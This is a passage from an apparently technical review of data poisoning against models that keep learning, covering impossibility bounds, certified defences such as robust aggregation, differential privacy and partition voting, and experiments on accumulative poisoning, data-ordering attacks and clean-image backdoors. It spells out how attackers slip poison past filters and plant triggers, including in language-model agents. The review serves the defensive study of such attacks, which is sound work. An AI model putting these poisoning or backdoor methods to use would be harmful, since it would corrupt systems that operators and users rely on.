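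*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) had already connected this averaging problem to training. It defines K as the largest difference between any two honest participants' gradients at the same weights. Training normally tries to bring the average honest gradient to zero, but with f false participants and h honest ones, no algorithm can guarantee to get its length below fK/h. With ten false participants and 90 honest ones, the limit is 0.11K. The limit doubles if the attacker can also delay messages, because the algorithm can't wait for everyone. If all honest data comes from the same distribution, K is zero and the limit disappears, so secure learning is possible as long as most participants are honest and each supplies enough data.

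Farhadkhani and colleagues use the equivalence theorem to extend the limit to poisoned data. No defence can guarantee an error smaller than f/h times the largest difference between the honest users' preferred models. Once half the users are false, no such guarantee is possible at all, because the server has no way to distinguish the honest users from the false ones.

The 2020 paper covers non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, but the examples that establish the limit use simple bowl-shaped losses. A guarantee for every loss must also hold for these, so it is subject to the limit. The limit doesn't show that any particular neural network will suffer that much error. A small gradient is also weaker evidence of a good model for a neural network than in the convex case, because training can stop at a point that is far from the best model.

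In the 2022 paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the limit makes large models fundamentally insecure. They calculate that if one user in a thousand is malicious and a model has a trillion weights, no method can guarantee a squared error below a million. That figure is a sum over all trillion weights. The unavoidable error is the square root of that sum, a thousand units, which is a thousandth of the maximum length the calculation assumes for honest vectors. Whether an error of this size matters depends on how sensitive the model is in the direction the attacker chooses, which the theorem doesn't cover.

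### Attacks spread over time

A model that learns from one stream can compare new data only with earlier data, because it has no simultaneous participants to compare with each other. Hu and Duan study a defender in this position, who sets the penalty for moving away from the old weights. They treat the contest with the attacker as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, and call each new dataset a task.

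They classify attacks by frequency, perturbation size and direction. An attack is frequent if it hits a constant fraction of all tasks, and infrequent if it hits only a fixed number, however long training continues. It is unbounded if the average squared size of each perturbation grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks. It is shifted if the perturbations push the data in a consistent direction, and non-shifted if they average to zero.

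| Frequency | Size | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Converges if the defender checks consecutive tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Converges, and faster with a tailored penalty |

The proofs for the first two rows use a model with a single weight that tracks a number, like the earlier running average. Suppose the true value is 10 and the attacker adds 2 to every task. If the penalty is so strong that the model never fully forgets its starting point, the model can't learn the true value even without an attack. If the penalty is weak enough for the model to forget it, the model converges to 12. The defender can't tell from the data alone whether there is an attack or the true value is 12.

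Against non-shifted noise, the defender does best by giving all tasks equal weight, which divides the variance of the noise by the number of tasks. A variance of 100 falls to 1 after 100 tasks and to 0.01 after 10,000. But if the attacker increases the variance in proportion to the number of tasks, the error never shrinks.

In both proofs, the attacker poisons every task. Hu and Duan's definition of a frequent attack also includes attacks that poison a tenth of the tasks, but the proofs don't show that a defence must fail in that case. The defender would have nine honest tasks for every poisoned one and might be able to tell them apart.

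To catch infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan check each task against the one before it. A large change in the weights could come from a poisoned task or from an honest one correcting earlier damage, so they combine the last two changes into a detection score that cancels the effect of everything earlier. If the score is far above its recent average, the system restores the weights it had before both updates. With a single weight, the score reduces to the difference between the two tasks' data values, so two neighbouring tasks that the attacker has shifted by the same amount produce a normal score, although the jump from the last honest task to the first poisoned one is still detectable.

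For linear regression in which the attacker changes only labels, Hu and Duan prove that the final error shrinks in proportion to K²/T, where K is now the number of poisoned tasks and T the total number. With ten poisoned tasks, K² is 100, so the guarantee is weak until the model has seen many more than 100 tasks. The method did better than this in two image-classification tests, in which Hu and Duan poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks out of 100. In the first test they trained only the last layer of a pretrained model, and in the second they trained a small neural network from scratch. The check caught every attack in both tests, including the first, where accuracy stayed deceptively stable during the attack.

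The exact method stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p weights, or three trillion for a million weights. Approximations can reduce this to a small multiple of p, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

Discarding suspicious tasks does not work against frequent attacks, because the system would discard nearly everything. For frequent, bounded, non-shifted noise, Hu and Duan instead adjust the penalty separately for each direction in weight space. The attacker does most damage in directions that the data constrains weakly. If honest data constrains one direction 100 times as strongly as another, the same noise can cause 100 times as much squared error in the weaker one. The defender raises the penalty in the vulnerable directions until no single direction is the best one to attack. This should make the model learn more slowly in those directions if there is no attack, since the standard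 penalty is already the best choice for clean data.

The benefit is speed, since noise that averages out to zero would eventually cancel out under the standard penalty too. More importantly, a real attacker need not use such noise. An attacker who can poison many tasks within a bounded budget would do better to push consistently in one direction, and Hu and Duan prove that no guarantee is possible in that case. Their result on bounded attacks is therefore less reassuring than it first appears.

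Hu and Duan's guarantees for both remedies apply only to linear regression, and the one for the tailored penalty needs further simplifying assumptions. They argue that the results are still informative about neural networks, because very large networks behave almost linearly while their weights stay close to where they started. That argument is stronger for a short series of updates than for a model that has been learning for years.

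The impossibility result covers only systems that rely on a penalty for changing the weights. Other systems store old examples and mix them into each new task. In Hu and Duan's tests, one such method, iCaRL, withstood infrequent attacks better than a standard penalty method because its stored clean examples kept pulling the model back, but it did considerably worse under frequent noise. Hu and Duan leave the theory of such systems to future work. Their proof also assumes that the defender has only the stream. If the attacker adds 2 to every task, an operator with even a few trusted examples from elsewhere can see that the model's answers are 2 too high.

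## Theory: defences that come with a guarantee

Several defences come with a certificate, which is a proven upper bound on an attacker's influence, but none can remove that influence completely. Every certificate assumes some limit on the attacker, such as a maximum number of false records, and obtaining one lowers the model's accuracy, slows its learning or takes more computing time.

### Robust aggregation

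A server that collects gradients can replace averaging with a rule whose output a few extreme vectors can't move far. Suppose five participants send gradients for a model with two weights. Four are honest and send (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (4, 5), which average (2.5, 3). The fifth sends (−20, −20).

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Add the vectors and divide by five | (−2, −1.6) |
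| Coordinate-wise median | Take the middle value for each weight separately | (2, 2) |
| Trimmed mean | For each weight, drop the highest and lowest values and average the rest | (2, 2.33) |
| Geometric median | Find the point with the smallest total distance to all five vectors | (2, 2) |
| Multi-Krum | Average the vectors that lie closest to their neighbours | (2.5, 2) |

The plain average has the wrong sign on both weights, so the model would move in the wrong direction. If the attacker sent (−2,000, −2,000) instead, the average would fall to about −398 on each weight, but the other four results would stay the same.

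Multi-Krum, as defined in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024), scores each vector by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of vectors and f is the number the server assumes are false. The server then averages the n − f − 2 vectors with the lowest scores. In the example, it averages two vectors, (2, 2) with a score of 3 and (3, 2) with a score of 6, and excludes the false vector, which scores 1,938. The original Krum rule keeps only the vector with the lowest score, (2, 2).

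If fewer than half the values for a weight are false, the coordinate-wise median stays within the range of the honest values, because at least one honest value is at or above the median and at least one is at or below it. The trimmed mean also stays within that range if there are f false values and the server drops at least f values at each end. For the geometric median, if h honest vectors all lie within a distance R of some point, then by the triangle inequality the result lies within 2hR/(h − f) of that point. With 90 honest participants and 10 false ones, this bound is 2.25R. With 51 and 49 it is 51R, which is too loose to be much use.

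These bounds get weaker as models grow. Suppose the honest values for each weight vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the model has a million weights. Small differences add up across the weights, so two honest gradients are typically about 1,414 apart. An attacker can send a vector that matches the honest average on every weight except one, where it is off by 1,000. That vector is also about 1,414 from a typical honest gradient, so Multi-Krum has no reason to reject it. (Experiments covered later exploit this kind of gap.)

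The coordinate-wise median would stop that attack, but the attacker can instead spread the damage across many weights. If the honest values for each weight follow a standard normal distribution, 10% false participants can shift each median by up to 0.14. Across a million weights, these shifts can form a vector of length 140.

All these figures are proportional to the standard deviation, so they double if honest participants disagree twice as much. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that no rule can remove the error this disagreement causes.

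Robust aggregation also discards some information from honest participants. If the honest participant who sent (4, 5) had sent (40, 50) instead, none of the four robust results would change.

These guarantees depend mainly on attackers being a minority, which offers little protection if one person can open a thousand accounts. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that Facebook reported removing around six billion fake accounts in 2019, and argue that safe learning requires cryptographically signed data from known sources. An operator with a single data stream can apply the same rules to the examples in each batch, but a burst of false examples could make up most of a batch.

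### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to stop a model from revealing any one person's data. The training procedure adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

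A smaller ε means more privacy. The definition also limits poisoning, since a false record can't have much effect either. If an attacker changes k records one at a time, each change multiplies a probability by at most e^ε, so all k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε).

Suppose a spam filter trained on clean data has a 0.1% chance of letting the attacker's message through. The bound on that chance under attack is:

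| Records changed | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 14.8% |
| 10 | 0.27% | No limit |
| 50 | 14.8% | No limit |
| 70 | No limit | No limit |

With ε = 0.1, the guarantee is useful against ten records but useless against 70, even if the dataset contains a million. With ε = 8, it is useless against even one record.

In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) use the bound to calculate the minimum number of records an attacker must change. They define a score that measures how far the trained model is, on average, from what the attacker wants. To divide that score by τ, the attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε records, so no number of changes can bring it to zero. With ε = 0.1, halving the score takes at least seven records and dividing it by 100 takes at least 47.

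Many practical methods satisfy only a weaker definition, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Under this definition, the bound no longer rules out a cost of zero once the attacker can change enough records. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001 and a cost that starts at its maximum, 93 records are enough.

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners directly. The attacks worked when the attacker could poison enough records, but they did less damage than the theoretical bound allows. Either the bound overestimates the possible damage or stronger attacks exist.

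The bound is for a fixed dataset. It should extend to a stream, even with an attacker who watches the model, if each update adds enough noise to be ε-private on its own. Each false record can then add at most one more factor of e^ε. But k is the number of false records since the last clean start, so an attacker who sends one a day would exhaust the guarantee in the example after ten weeks.

Private training commonly clips each example's gradient and adds noise to the sum. The noise reduces accuracy, especially in large models. For example, with a clipping limit of 1, the summed gradients of 100 examples have a length of at most 100. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on each of a million weights, its length is about 1,000. The noise tends to cancel out over many updates, but the model needs larger batches or more time to learn the same thing. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin,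 Wicker and colleagues, 2025) notes that private training can also introduce harmful biases, such as discriminatory effects.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

An operator can also limit each record's influence by training many separate models. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each record to one of several groups with a hash function, a fixed calculation that depends only on the record. It then trains one model on each group and combines their predictions by vote. Adding or removing a record changes only one group, so it changes at most one vote.

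Suppose 1,000 models vote on an email, 700 for spam and 300 against. Each record an attacker inserts or deletes can flip at most one vote, which narrows the gap of 400 by two. The verdict is therefore guaranteed to stay the same after any 199 insertions or deletions. Altering a record counts as a deletion and an insertion, so it can use up two of the 199.

This method works with neural networks, however strange a false record is, but each model is trained on only a small part of the data. For at least half the test images, Levine and Feizi could certify the answer against more than 500 insertions or deletions on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs. The method does better if only the labels can be false, because every model can then train on all the images, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. The figures then rose to over 600 false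 labels on MNIST and over 300 on CIFAR-10.

Several variants share data between models. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each record in several models according to a fixed pattern, which strengthens the certificates. Bagging trains the models on random subsets that may overlap, but its guarantees are only probabilistic, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023).

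Voting may not leave much room for improvement. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n examples to learn, a dataset of N examples can tolerate a number of false ones roughly proportional to N/n. If so, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn as efficiently as possible.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to language models, which choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Making a model produce a particular harmful output is usually harder than changing its output in any way, and the paper treats the two separately. Suppose 20 models vote on the next token, with ten votes for A, six for B, four for C and none for a harmful token T. Moving two votes from A to B creates a tie, so an attacker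 may be able to change the output with two false records. To make T win, the attacker needs at least six false records.

Their largest test used 50,000 examples of software agents choosing tools. They split these into 500 groups and trained an adapter for a billion-weight model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different valid tool. The voting system chose the right tool 67% of the time, against 40% for the model without this training. But a response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, up from 0.3 seconds. Adapting only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

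The certificates were much weaker in tests on human preference data, where Ghitu and Wicker used only 20 groups. The basic method could guarantee that about the first six tokens of a response would stay the same with one false record, but only half a token or less on average with nine. When they poisoned 10% of the data with a known attack, voting still reduced the highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. But no certificate covers an attack that large, because ten well-placed records can be enough to change the vote of 20 models, so the result is evidence only about the attack they tried.

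### Why repeated updating strains these certificates

A certificate for a fixed dataset covers every set of false records up to the stated number. That includes records an attacker chooses after watching the model, so reacting to the model doesn't by itself defeat the guarantee. But the theorem requires the honest data to be the same with or without the attack. In a recommender, one successful manipulation changes what people see and therefore what they click on. Those honest clicks then enter other groups, so a single false record can affect many votes.

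False records also accumulate, so if the models keep training without restarting, the limit of 199 in the spam example applies to the system's whole life. The operator can discard old data and retrain from scratch, but must do so for 1,000 models each time. Levine and Feizi's theorem also requires each model to depend only on the contents of its group, so they sort the records and fix the random numbers used in training. A system that learns from records as they arrive would have to process each group's stream separately and reproducibly.

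A more basic problem is that the guarantee applies to honest records too. If no 199 new records can change how the filter classifies an email, 199 correct reports of a new kind of spam can't change it either. An operator who wants the model to learn quickly from a few users has to accept a weak certificate.

### Bounding every reachable weight

An operator can avoid training hundreds of models by calculating how far an attacker could have moved the weights of one. Sosnin and colleagues do this by keeping a lower and an upper limit for every weight. At each update, they work out the smallest and largest gradient that any allowed poisoning could produce, and widen the limits accordingly. Afterwards, they check whether every set of weights within the limits gives the same answer. They assume that the attacker can't affect the order of the data, the starting weights or settings such as the learning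 rate.

The calculation typically less than doubles the training time, but its limits can become much too wide. Suppose the running average from the first section lies somewhere between 9 and 11, the learning rate is 0.1 and the next honest number is 10. The real update would move 9 to 9.1 and 11 to 10.9, which narrows the range. But the calculation treats the weight and its gradient as independent, so it pairs each end of the range with the gradient that pushes it furthest outward and gets a range of 8.9 to 11.1. After 50 honest updates, the calculated range would be 117 times as wide as at the start, while the true range would have almost disappeared. This widening is a serious weakness for a model that never stops learning. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required large batches or few passes through the data.

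Exact calculation avoids this but takes far longer. In a test with 128 data points, a ten-weight model and one false label, the simple method took 2.2 seconds and gave limits with a total width of 340. An exact method reduced the width to 15 but took 54 minutes. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) develops exact certificates for ordinary training under a broad range of attacks. Such methods are unlikely to handle large datasets quickly. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove that finding the exact number of false labels needed to change one answer is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. Unless P = NP, no method can solve every such problem efficiently. Gupta and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds instead.

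For larger networks, Sosnin and colleagues freeze most of the weights and bound only the final layers. They applied this to a small network for classifying eye scans, which they updated with images of a disease it hadn't seen. The network was guaranteed to stay at least as accurate as before the update until about 600 of the 3,000 new images in each batch had false labels. On MNIST, their method produced certificates in seconds, while voting with 3,000 models had taken about 20 hours. But voting gave stronger guarantees in every case they compared.

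### Attackers who watch and react

The certificates for voting and weight limits apply to data the operator already has. Bose and colleagues instead bound the damage in advance for a model that keeps learning indefinitely. They assume the dynamic attacker described earlier, who has a fixed probability ν of supplying each new example. The attacker's examples must come from an allowed set, such as vectors up to a certain length.

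The attacker wants to maximise some measure of harm, averaged over time. A greedy calculation isn't enough, because the attacker may plan ahead. Bose and colleagues deal with this by choosing a function λ that gives every possible set of weights θ a score. They then calculate

B = the largest possible value of [harm(θ) + expected λ(θ′) − λ(θ)]

where θ′ is the weights after the next update, and the maximum is over all weights and all examples the attacker could send. They prove that the long-run average harm can't exceed B. By definition, the harm at each step is at most B plus the expected fall in the score. Over many steps, the rises and falls in the score cancel, apart from the difference between the first and last values, which becomes negligible when averaged over time. Any λ gives a valid bound, so they search for the one that gives the lowest.

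In the running-average example, honest users always send 10, the attacker supplies 5% of the numbers, and η = 0.1. Suppose the attacker can send any number within 90 of the honest value, and the harm is the squared error. If λ is a constant times the squared error, the best constant is about 7.5, which gives a bound of 52. The actual worst case is 40.5, which the attacker achieves by always sending 100. With η = 0.01, the bound falls to 24 and the worst case to 22.

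The certificate can therefore help an operator choose a learning rate and other settings. Bose and colleagues minimise

loss without an attack + κ × certificate

where κ sets how much protection matters. They average this over several related datasets, because an operator doesn't know the future data in advance. For instance, they chose settings with pairs of digits such as 4 and 9, then used those settings for a classifier that distinguishes 1 from 7. However, the first term measures the loss after the model has settled on unchanging data. It doesn't penalise a model for being slow to adapt, so in the running-average example, the formula would always favour a smaller learning rate.

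To estimate an average, they add random noise to each update, using the formula to choose the noise's shape, and report that this greatly reduced the error in tests with 20-dimensional data. This is puzzling because, in the formula as published, noise increases both the ordinary loss and the certificate, so the best amount should be zero.

They also tested linear classifiers on three sets of images, with attackers supplying 1% to 5% of the data. A second set of tests used a linear model that scores chatbot responses for helpfulness and correctness. For both, a frozen neural network converted each input into a list of numbers, which they reduced to the 30 directions with the most variation. None of the attacks they tried on the image classifiers did more harm than the certified maximum. For the scoring model, poorly chosen settings led to much weaker certificates and more successful attacks.

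The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it allows short periods of severe harm. It also assumes that honest data always comes from the same distribution, and that the attacker can't send a burst of examples except by chance. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. In 2026, Ghitu and Wicker calculated certificates for language models with up to four billion weights, but these cover a fixed set of training data. No certificate like Bose and colleagues' appears to exist yet for a language model that keeps learning. An operator who wants one now would have to freeze the language model and continuously update only a small linear layer on top of it. That layer can learn new ways to combine the model's existing features but can't create new features.

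## Experiments on classifiers that learn from a stream

Most classifiers that learn from a stream have no certificate, so the evidence about their weaknesses comes from experiments. Researchers ran the main experiments between 2018 and 2021, using small datasets and mostly white-box attackers.

### Where in the stream to attack

Wang and Chaudhuri tested their planned attacks on linear classifiers, each learning from a stream of 400 examples. They used artificial points in two clusters, handwritten 1s and 7s, pictures of sandals and boots, and a public collection of spam. Each classifier started from weights learned on separate clean data and reached more than 90% accuracy on a clean stream. The planned attacks did more damage than flipping labels or using poison designed for a fixed dataset, which ignores the order of the examples. The planned attacks were highly effective on every dataset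 except the artificial points.

The best part of the stream to attack depended on the attacker's goal and on the learning rate. If the rate was constant or shrank slowly, an attacker who cared only about the final model did best by altering examples near the end, while one who wanted errors throughout usually did better by altering those near the beginning. If the rate shrank quickly, both attackers did best by altering examples at the beginning. For the handwritten digits, the fast schedule cut the rate from 0.25 on the first example to about 0.0006 on the 400th, while the slow schedule cut it from 0.1 to 0.005.

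The attacks worked better against the fast schedule, and the semi-online setting seemed easier to attack than the fully online one. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that both results occur because the classifier under attack depends heavily on a few examples. They recommend averaging the weights over the most recent half of the updates, but they didn't test this.

Neither finding applies directly to a model that must learn indefinitely, because its learning rate can't shrink towards zero and people use every version of it. But an operator who releases a new version every few hours recreates the semi-online setting each time, and an attacker who knows the schedule could concentrate on the data that arrives just before a release.

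### Filtering the stream

In their 2019 study, Wang and colleagues analysed four defences that decide which examples may update a linear classifier.

| Defence | What it accepts | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Norm limit | Inputs up to a maximum length | Always: the attacker can quickly reach any target classifier |
| Labelling oracle | Inputs that an independent annotator has labelled | If correctly labelled inputs, including very small ones, push straight towards the target |
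| Distance to centroid | Examples close to the average of their class | If the limit is wide enough to include the all-zero input |
| Slab | Examples close to their class average, measured only along the line joining the two averages | If the limit is wide enough to include the all-zero input |

The all-zero input matters because each example moves the weights parallel to its input. If a filter accepts small inputs on every side of zero, the attacker can move the weights in any direction in small steps. Under the norm limit, the number of poisoned examples needed grows only logarithmically with the desired precision, so getting ten times closer to the target always takes the same number of extra examples.

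Slab can prevent this if its limit is small enough. Suppose that spam averages +1 and ordinary mail −1 along the line between them. With a limit of 0.8, the filter accepts spam between 0.2 and 1.8, and ordinary mail between −1.8 and −0.2. Every accepted example then strengthens the correct distinction, so no number of them can reverse it. With a limit of 1.2, the attacker can send an example labelled spam at −0.2, which weakens the distinction. But Slab doesn't restrict pushes at right angles to the line, so an attacker whose target doesn't require reversing the distinction may still succeed.

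Wang and colleagues then tested every defence except the labelling oracle, because they had no suitable labelling function. In one set of tests, the attacker tried to reverse the classifier by adding poison at the end of a clean stream. For handwritten digits, the attacker added 100 poisoned images after 8,000 clean ones. The attack usually succeeded when the filters were loose. The Slab filter could block it while accepting 70% to 80% of the clean examples. The distance-to-centroid filter needed a tighter limit, probably because images differ from their class average in hundreds of harmless ways, all of which add to the distance.

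In the other tests, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream at random positions and tried to cause errors throughout the stream. The slab filter again worked best, and filters that kept 70% or 90% of the clean data usually gave the lowest error. Stricter filters discarded too many clean examples. The distance-to-centroid filter worked better than the norm limit on tumour records, digits and clothing, but not on film reviews.

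The film reviews were also the easiest to attack, and with weak defences the attacker caused more errors than there were poisoned examples. Two proofs suggest why. In a task with one feature, an attacker who adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean data. In a task with 10,000 features, where each clean example teaches the model about only one of them, the same share of poisoned examples makes the model wrong on at least half of the first million clean examples, with probability above 99%. Ten clean examples raise the weights by about 5 in total, while one poisoned example can lower 1,000 weights slightly, by about 16 in total.

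The slab and distance-to-centroid defenses need class averages calculated from clean data that the attacker can't change. In a real stream those averages go out of date. If the operator updates them from the stream, an attacker may be able to move them gradually, as in Kloft and Laskov's intrusion detector.

Collinge and colleagues used the current model as a filter, rejecting any example whose label the model gave a probability below 10%. They tested this rule on a classifier for all ten digits, with an attacker who supplied 10% of the data and wanted the classifier to confuse 6s with 9s. The attack raised the rate of that error from 12% to 25%, and the rule removed the effect entirely.

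An attacker who knows the rule can choose poisoned points that it barely accepts. In the earlier worked example, the model gave the poisoned point at x = 3 a 5% chance of having its label, so the rule would reject it. A point at x = 2.19 would pass and still move the weight about 70% as far as the point at x = 3. Once the weight had fallen from 1 to 0.5, the model would be less certain, and the rule would accept points up to about x = 4.39. A point there would move the weight twice as far as the one at x = 2.19. The rule can also block legitimate examples of something new. Collinge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and argue that the rule at least forces attackers to be subtler and more persistent.

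Their second defence runs two classifiers on the same stream, with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.0001, and combines their answers:

answer = λ × fast learner + (1 − λ) × slow learner

The system keeps adjusting λ to minimise the loss on 200 clean examples. In normal use λ was 0.92, the highest value allowed, so the fast learner had the most influence. When an attacker began poisoning 17% of the data, λ gradually fell to 0.08, the lowest value allowed, and returned to 0.92 after the fast learner recovered. This limited the damage from a temporary attack aimed at overall accuracy. A targeted attack might barely change the loss on the 200 examples, in which case λ would stay high.

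### Accumulative poisoning

Both of Collinge and colleagues' defences react to examples or losses that look wrong. Pang and colleagues designed the accumulative attack described in the theory section so that nothing looks wrong during a long preparation, until one final batch, the trigger, wrecks the model. The attacker chooses each preparatory batch so that its gradient has a large inner product with

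∇ℓ(ordinary batch) + λ∇⟨∇ℓ(validation), ∇ℓ(trigger)⟩

Each training step moves the model against the gradient of the poisoned batch. The first term ensures that this step also reduces the loss on ordinary data, which keeps accuracy steady. The second term is the direction in which the inner product between the gradients on validation data and on the trigger rises fastest. Stepping against it lowers that inner product until it is negative, after which a step that reduces the loss on the trigger increases the loss on other data. The attacker uses λ to set the weight of this second goal.

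Pang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 20,000 updates and reached 83.38% accuracy. A poisoned batch alone cut accuracy to 72.07%. In the accumulative attack, 1,000 preparatory updates lowered accuracy only to 82.09%, but one further update on a clean batch, the trigger, cut it to 27.66%. A poisoned trigger needed less preparation, cutting accuracy to 34.36% after 200 preparatory updates, while a clean trigger cut it to 41.71% after 500.

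An operator watching accuracy would have seen it fall by 1.3 points over 1,000 updates, which could easily be ordinary variation. Accuracy measures how well the current weights work, but the attack changes how the next update will affect them. The operator could catch the collapse by applying each update to a copy of the model and testing the copy before releasing it. To repair the damage, the operator would need to restore a copy saved before the preparation began, because the weights from one update earlier are already fragile.

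Both results come from runs that clipped gradients to length 10. The plain attack multiplies the loss on its batch by 20, producing a long gradient, which clipping shortens. The accumulative attack can use shorter gradients because it acts over many steps. The table gives the accuracy after the final update.

| Clipping limit | Plain poisoned batch | Clean batch after preparation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.12% | 21.73% |
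| 10 | 72.07% | 27.66% |
| 1 | 83.39% | 69.54% |
| 0.1 | 83.68% | 80.98% |

A tight enough limit therefore blunts the attack, but it also slows learning.

The largest drops in accuracy, including the fall to 27.66%, come from simulated federated learning, in which the attacker rewrote the gradients directly. They don't show what a user could achieve by uploading altered photographs. In the tests of ordinary online learning, the attacker could only make small changes to images. The final update then lowered accuracy by about 3 to 12 percentage points, compared with less than 3 for a poisoned batch without preparation, so preparation makes an attack through data several times stronger. An attacker who altered only 10% of the images could still lower accuracy by about 6 points, from 81.37% to 75.14%.

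The attacker also had the weights at every step and knew the trigger batch in advance. In the federated tests, they knew the random seeds too. By default, they could alter everything the model learned from during preparation.

Four methods of detecting unusual inputs had more trouble with the accumulative poison than with the plain kind. In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) found a better signal by comparing the current model's answer on each new image with an old copy's answer. The attacker tailors poison to the current weights, so the two answers differ more on poisoned images than on clean ones. Older copies made the poisoned and clean images easier to tell apart. Their defence tries to undo the manipulation in suspicious images instead of discarding them. It improved robustness in their tests, but an attacker who could obtain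 the old copy might design images that get similar answers from both models.

### Changing only the order

An attacker may be able to manipulate a model by reordering its training data, without altering any of it. A model that trains on batch A and then batch B ends up with slightly different weights than if it had trained on B first, because the second gradient depends on the weights produced by the first step. For two batches, the difference is on the order of η², where η is the learning rate, but an attacker can order a whole pass through the data so that these differences add up.

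In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) tested this with an attacker who can't see the model. The attacker watches the first pass through the data, trains a substitute model on it, and ranks the examples by the substitute's loss. From the second pass onwards, the attacker feeds the examples to the real model in a harmful order, such as easiest first. The ranges below cover four such orders.

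| Dataset | Normal accuracy | Whole batches reordered | Individual examples rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of image) | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of image) | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News (news articles) | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

The last column understates the damage to the image classifiers because it gives the best version of each model, which came from the first pass, before the attacker had interfered. Once the attack began, the models did little better than guessing. Even a single bad pass had a lasting effect in one test, where the attacker reordered batches only in the tenth of 100 passes and the model was still 3 points behind at the end.

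Drawing new batches for every pass was a good defence against the milder attack, in which whole batches are reordered. That attack then reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 2 points, but rearranging individual images still left the best model at about 35% accuracy.

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only clean images with correct labels. They searched for groups of clean images whose combined gradient resembled the gradient of images carrying a trigger. When the trigger was a flag-like pattern over the image, the backdoor worked on 91% of test images if the attacker knew the model's weights and up to 68% if not. Ordinary poisoned images worked on over 99%. A trigger made of nine white lines worked on at most 34% with knowledge of the weights and 18% without. Besides reordering the data, the attacker in this method chooses which images the model sees and how often.

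Most of these attacks require control of part of the training system, such as the storage or the software that loads the data, so someone who only submits data can't carry them out. But a model that learns from a stream trains on examples in the order they arrive, so an attacker with many accounts could time genuine submissions to form a harmful sequence, such as a long run of a single class. In the tests of a single bad pass, batches that each contained only one class did the most harm.

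Later work has found narrower effects. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concluded that reordering real data was unlikely to steer training to one exact set of weights. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose and ordered the first 100 of 60,000 digit images to make parts of the network stop responding. After five passes, accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% for normal training. Some of that small difference may be due to chance, because they ran each condition once and arranging 20 images did more harm than arranging 50.

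Adding 200 artificial images with the same label was much more harmful, and usually left accuracy at 86% to 88%. A model that failed on only one of the ten digits would lose about as much accuracy, so the drop may not mean general damage. When Li and colleagues added 2,000 such images spread across all ten labels, the model recovered almost completely.

### Clipping and noise

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, looked for a defence that doesn't depend on recognising poisoned examples. They found that poisoned examples tended to produce longer gradients than clean ones, and that the two sets of gradients pointed in different directions. The difference in length was larger when they retrained an existing model, because it had already learned the clean data and so produced short gradients on it. They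 therefore clipped each example's gradient and added random noise, as in private training, though they often added too little noise for the bound described earlier to guarantee useful protection.

The first test used a linear classifier for pictures of dresses and coats. Poison equal to 40% of the clean data, made by flipping labels at random, reduced the classifier's accuracy by 2.8% without clipping and 1.1% with a clipping limit of 4. Clipping didn't help against a stronger attack, which reduced accuracy by 17.8% without clipping and 21.7% with a limit of 2.

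The stronger attack used 4,320 poisoned images, but only three were distinct, and one image of a coat appeared 3,970 times. Clipping limits the influence of each copy, but not their combined influence. Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic, but in a stream open to anyone, sending the same item thousands of times may be the easiest attack. An operator could remove exact copies, but the attacker could then vary them slightly.

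They also tested targeted attacks, in which an attacker poisons the retraining data to change the model's answer on one chosen input. With a single poisoned example, a clipping limit of 0.1 cut the success rate from 47% to 9% on shopping records. On CIFAR-10, it cut the rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost almost half its accuracy. Combining clipping with noise gave about the same protection on CIFAR-10, with a 15% loss of accuracy.

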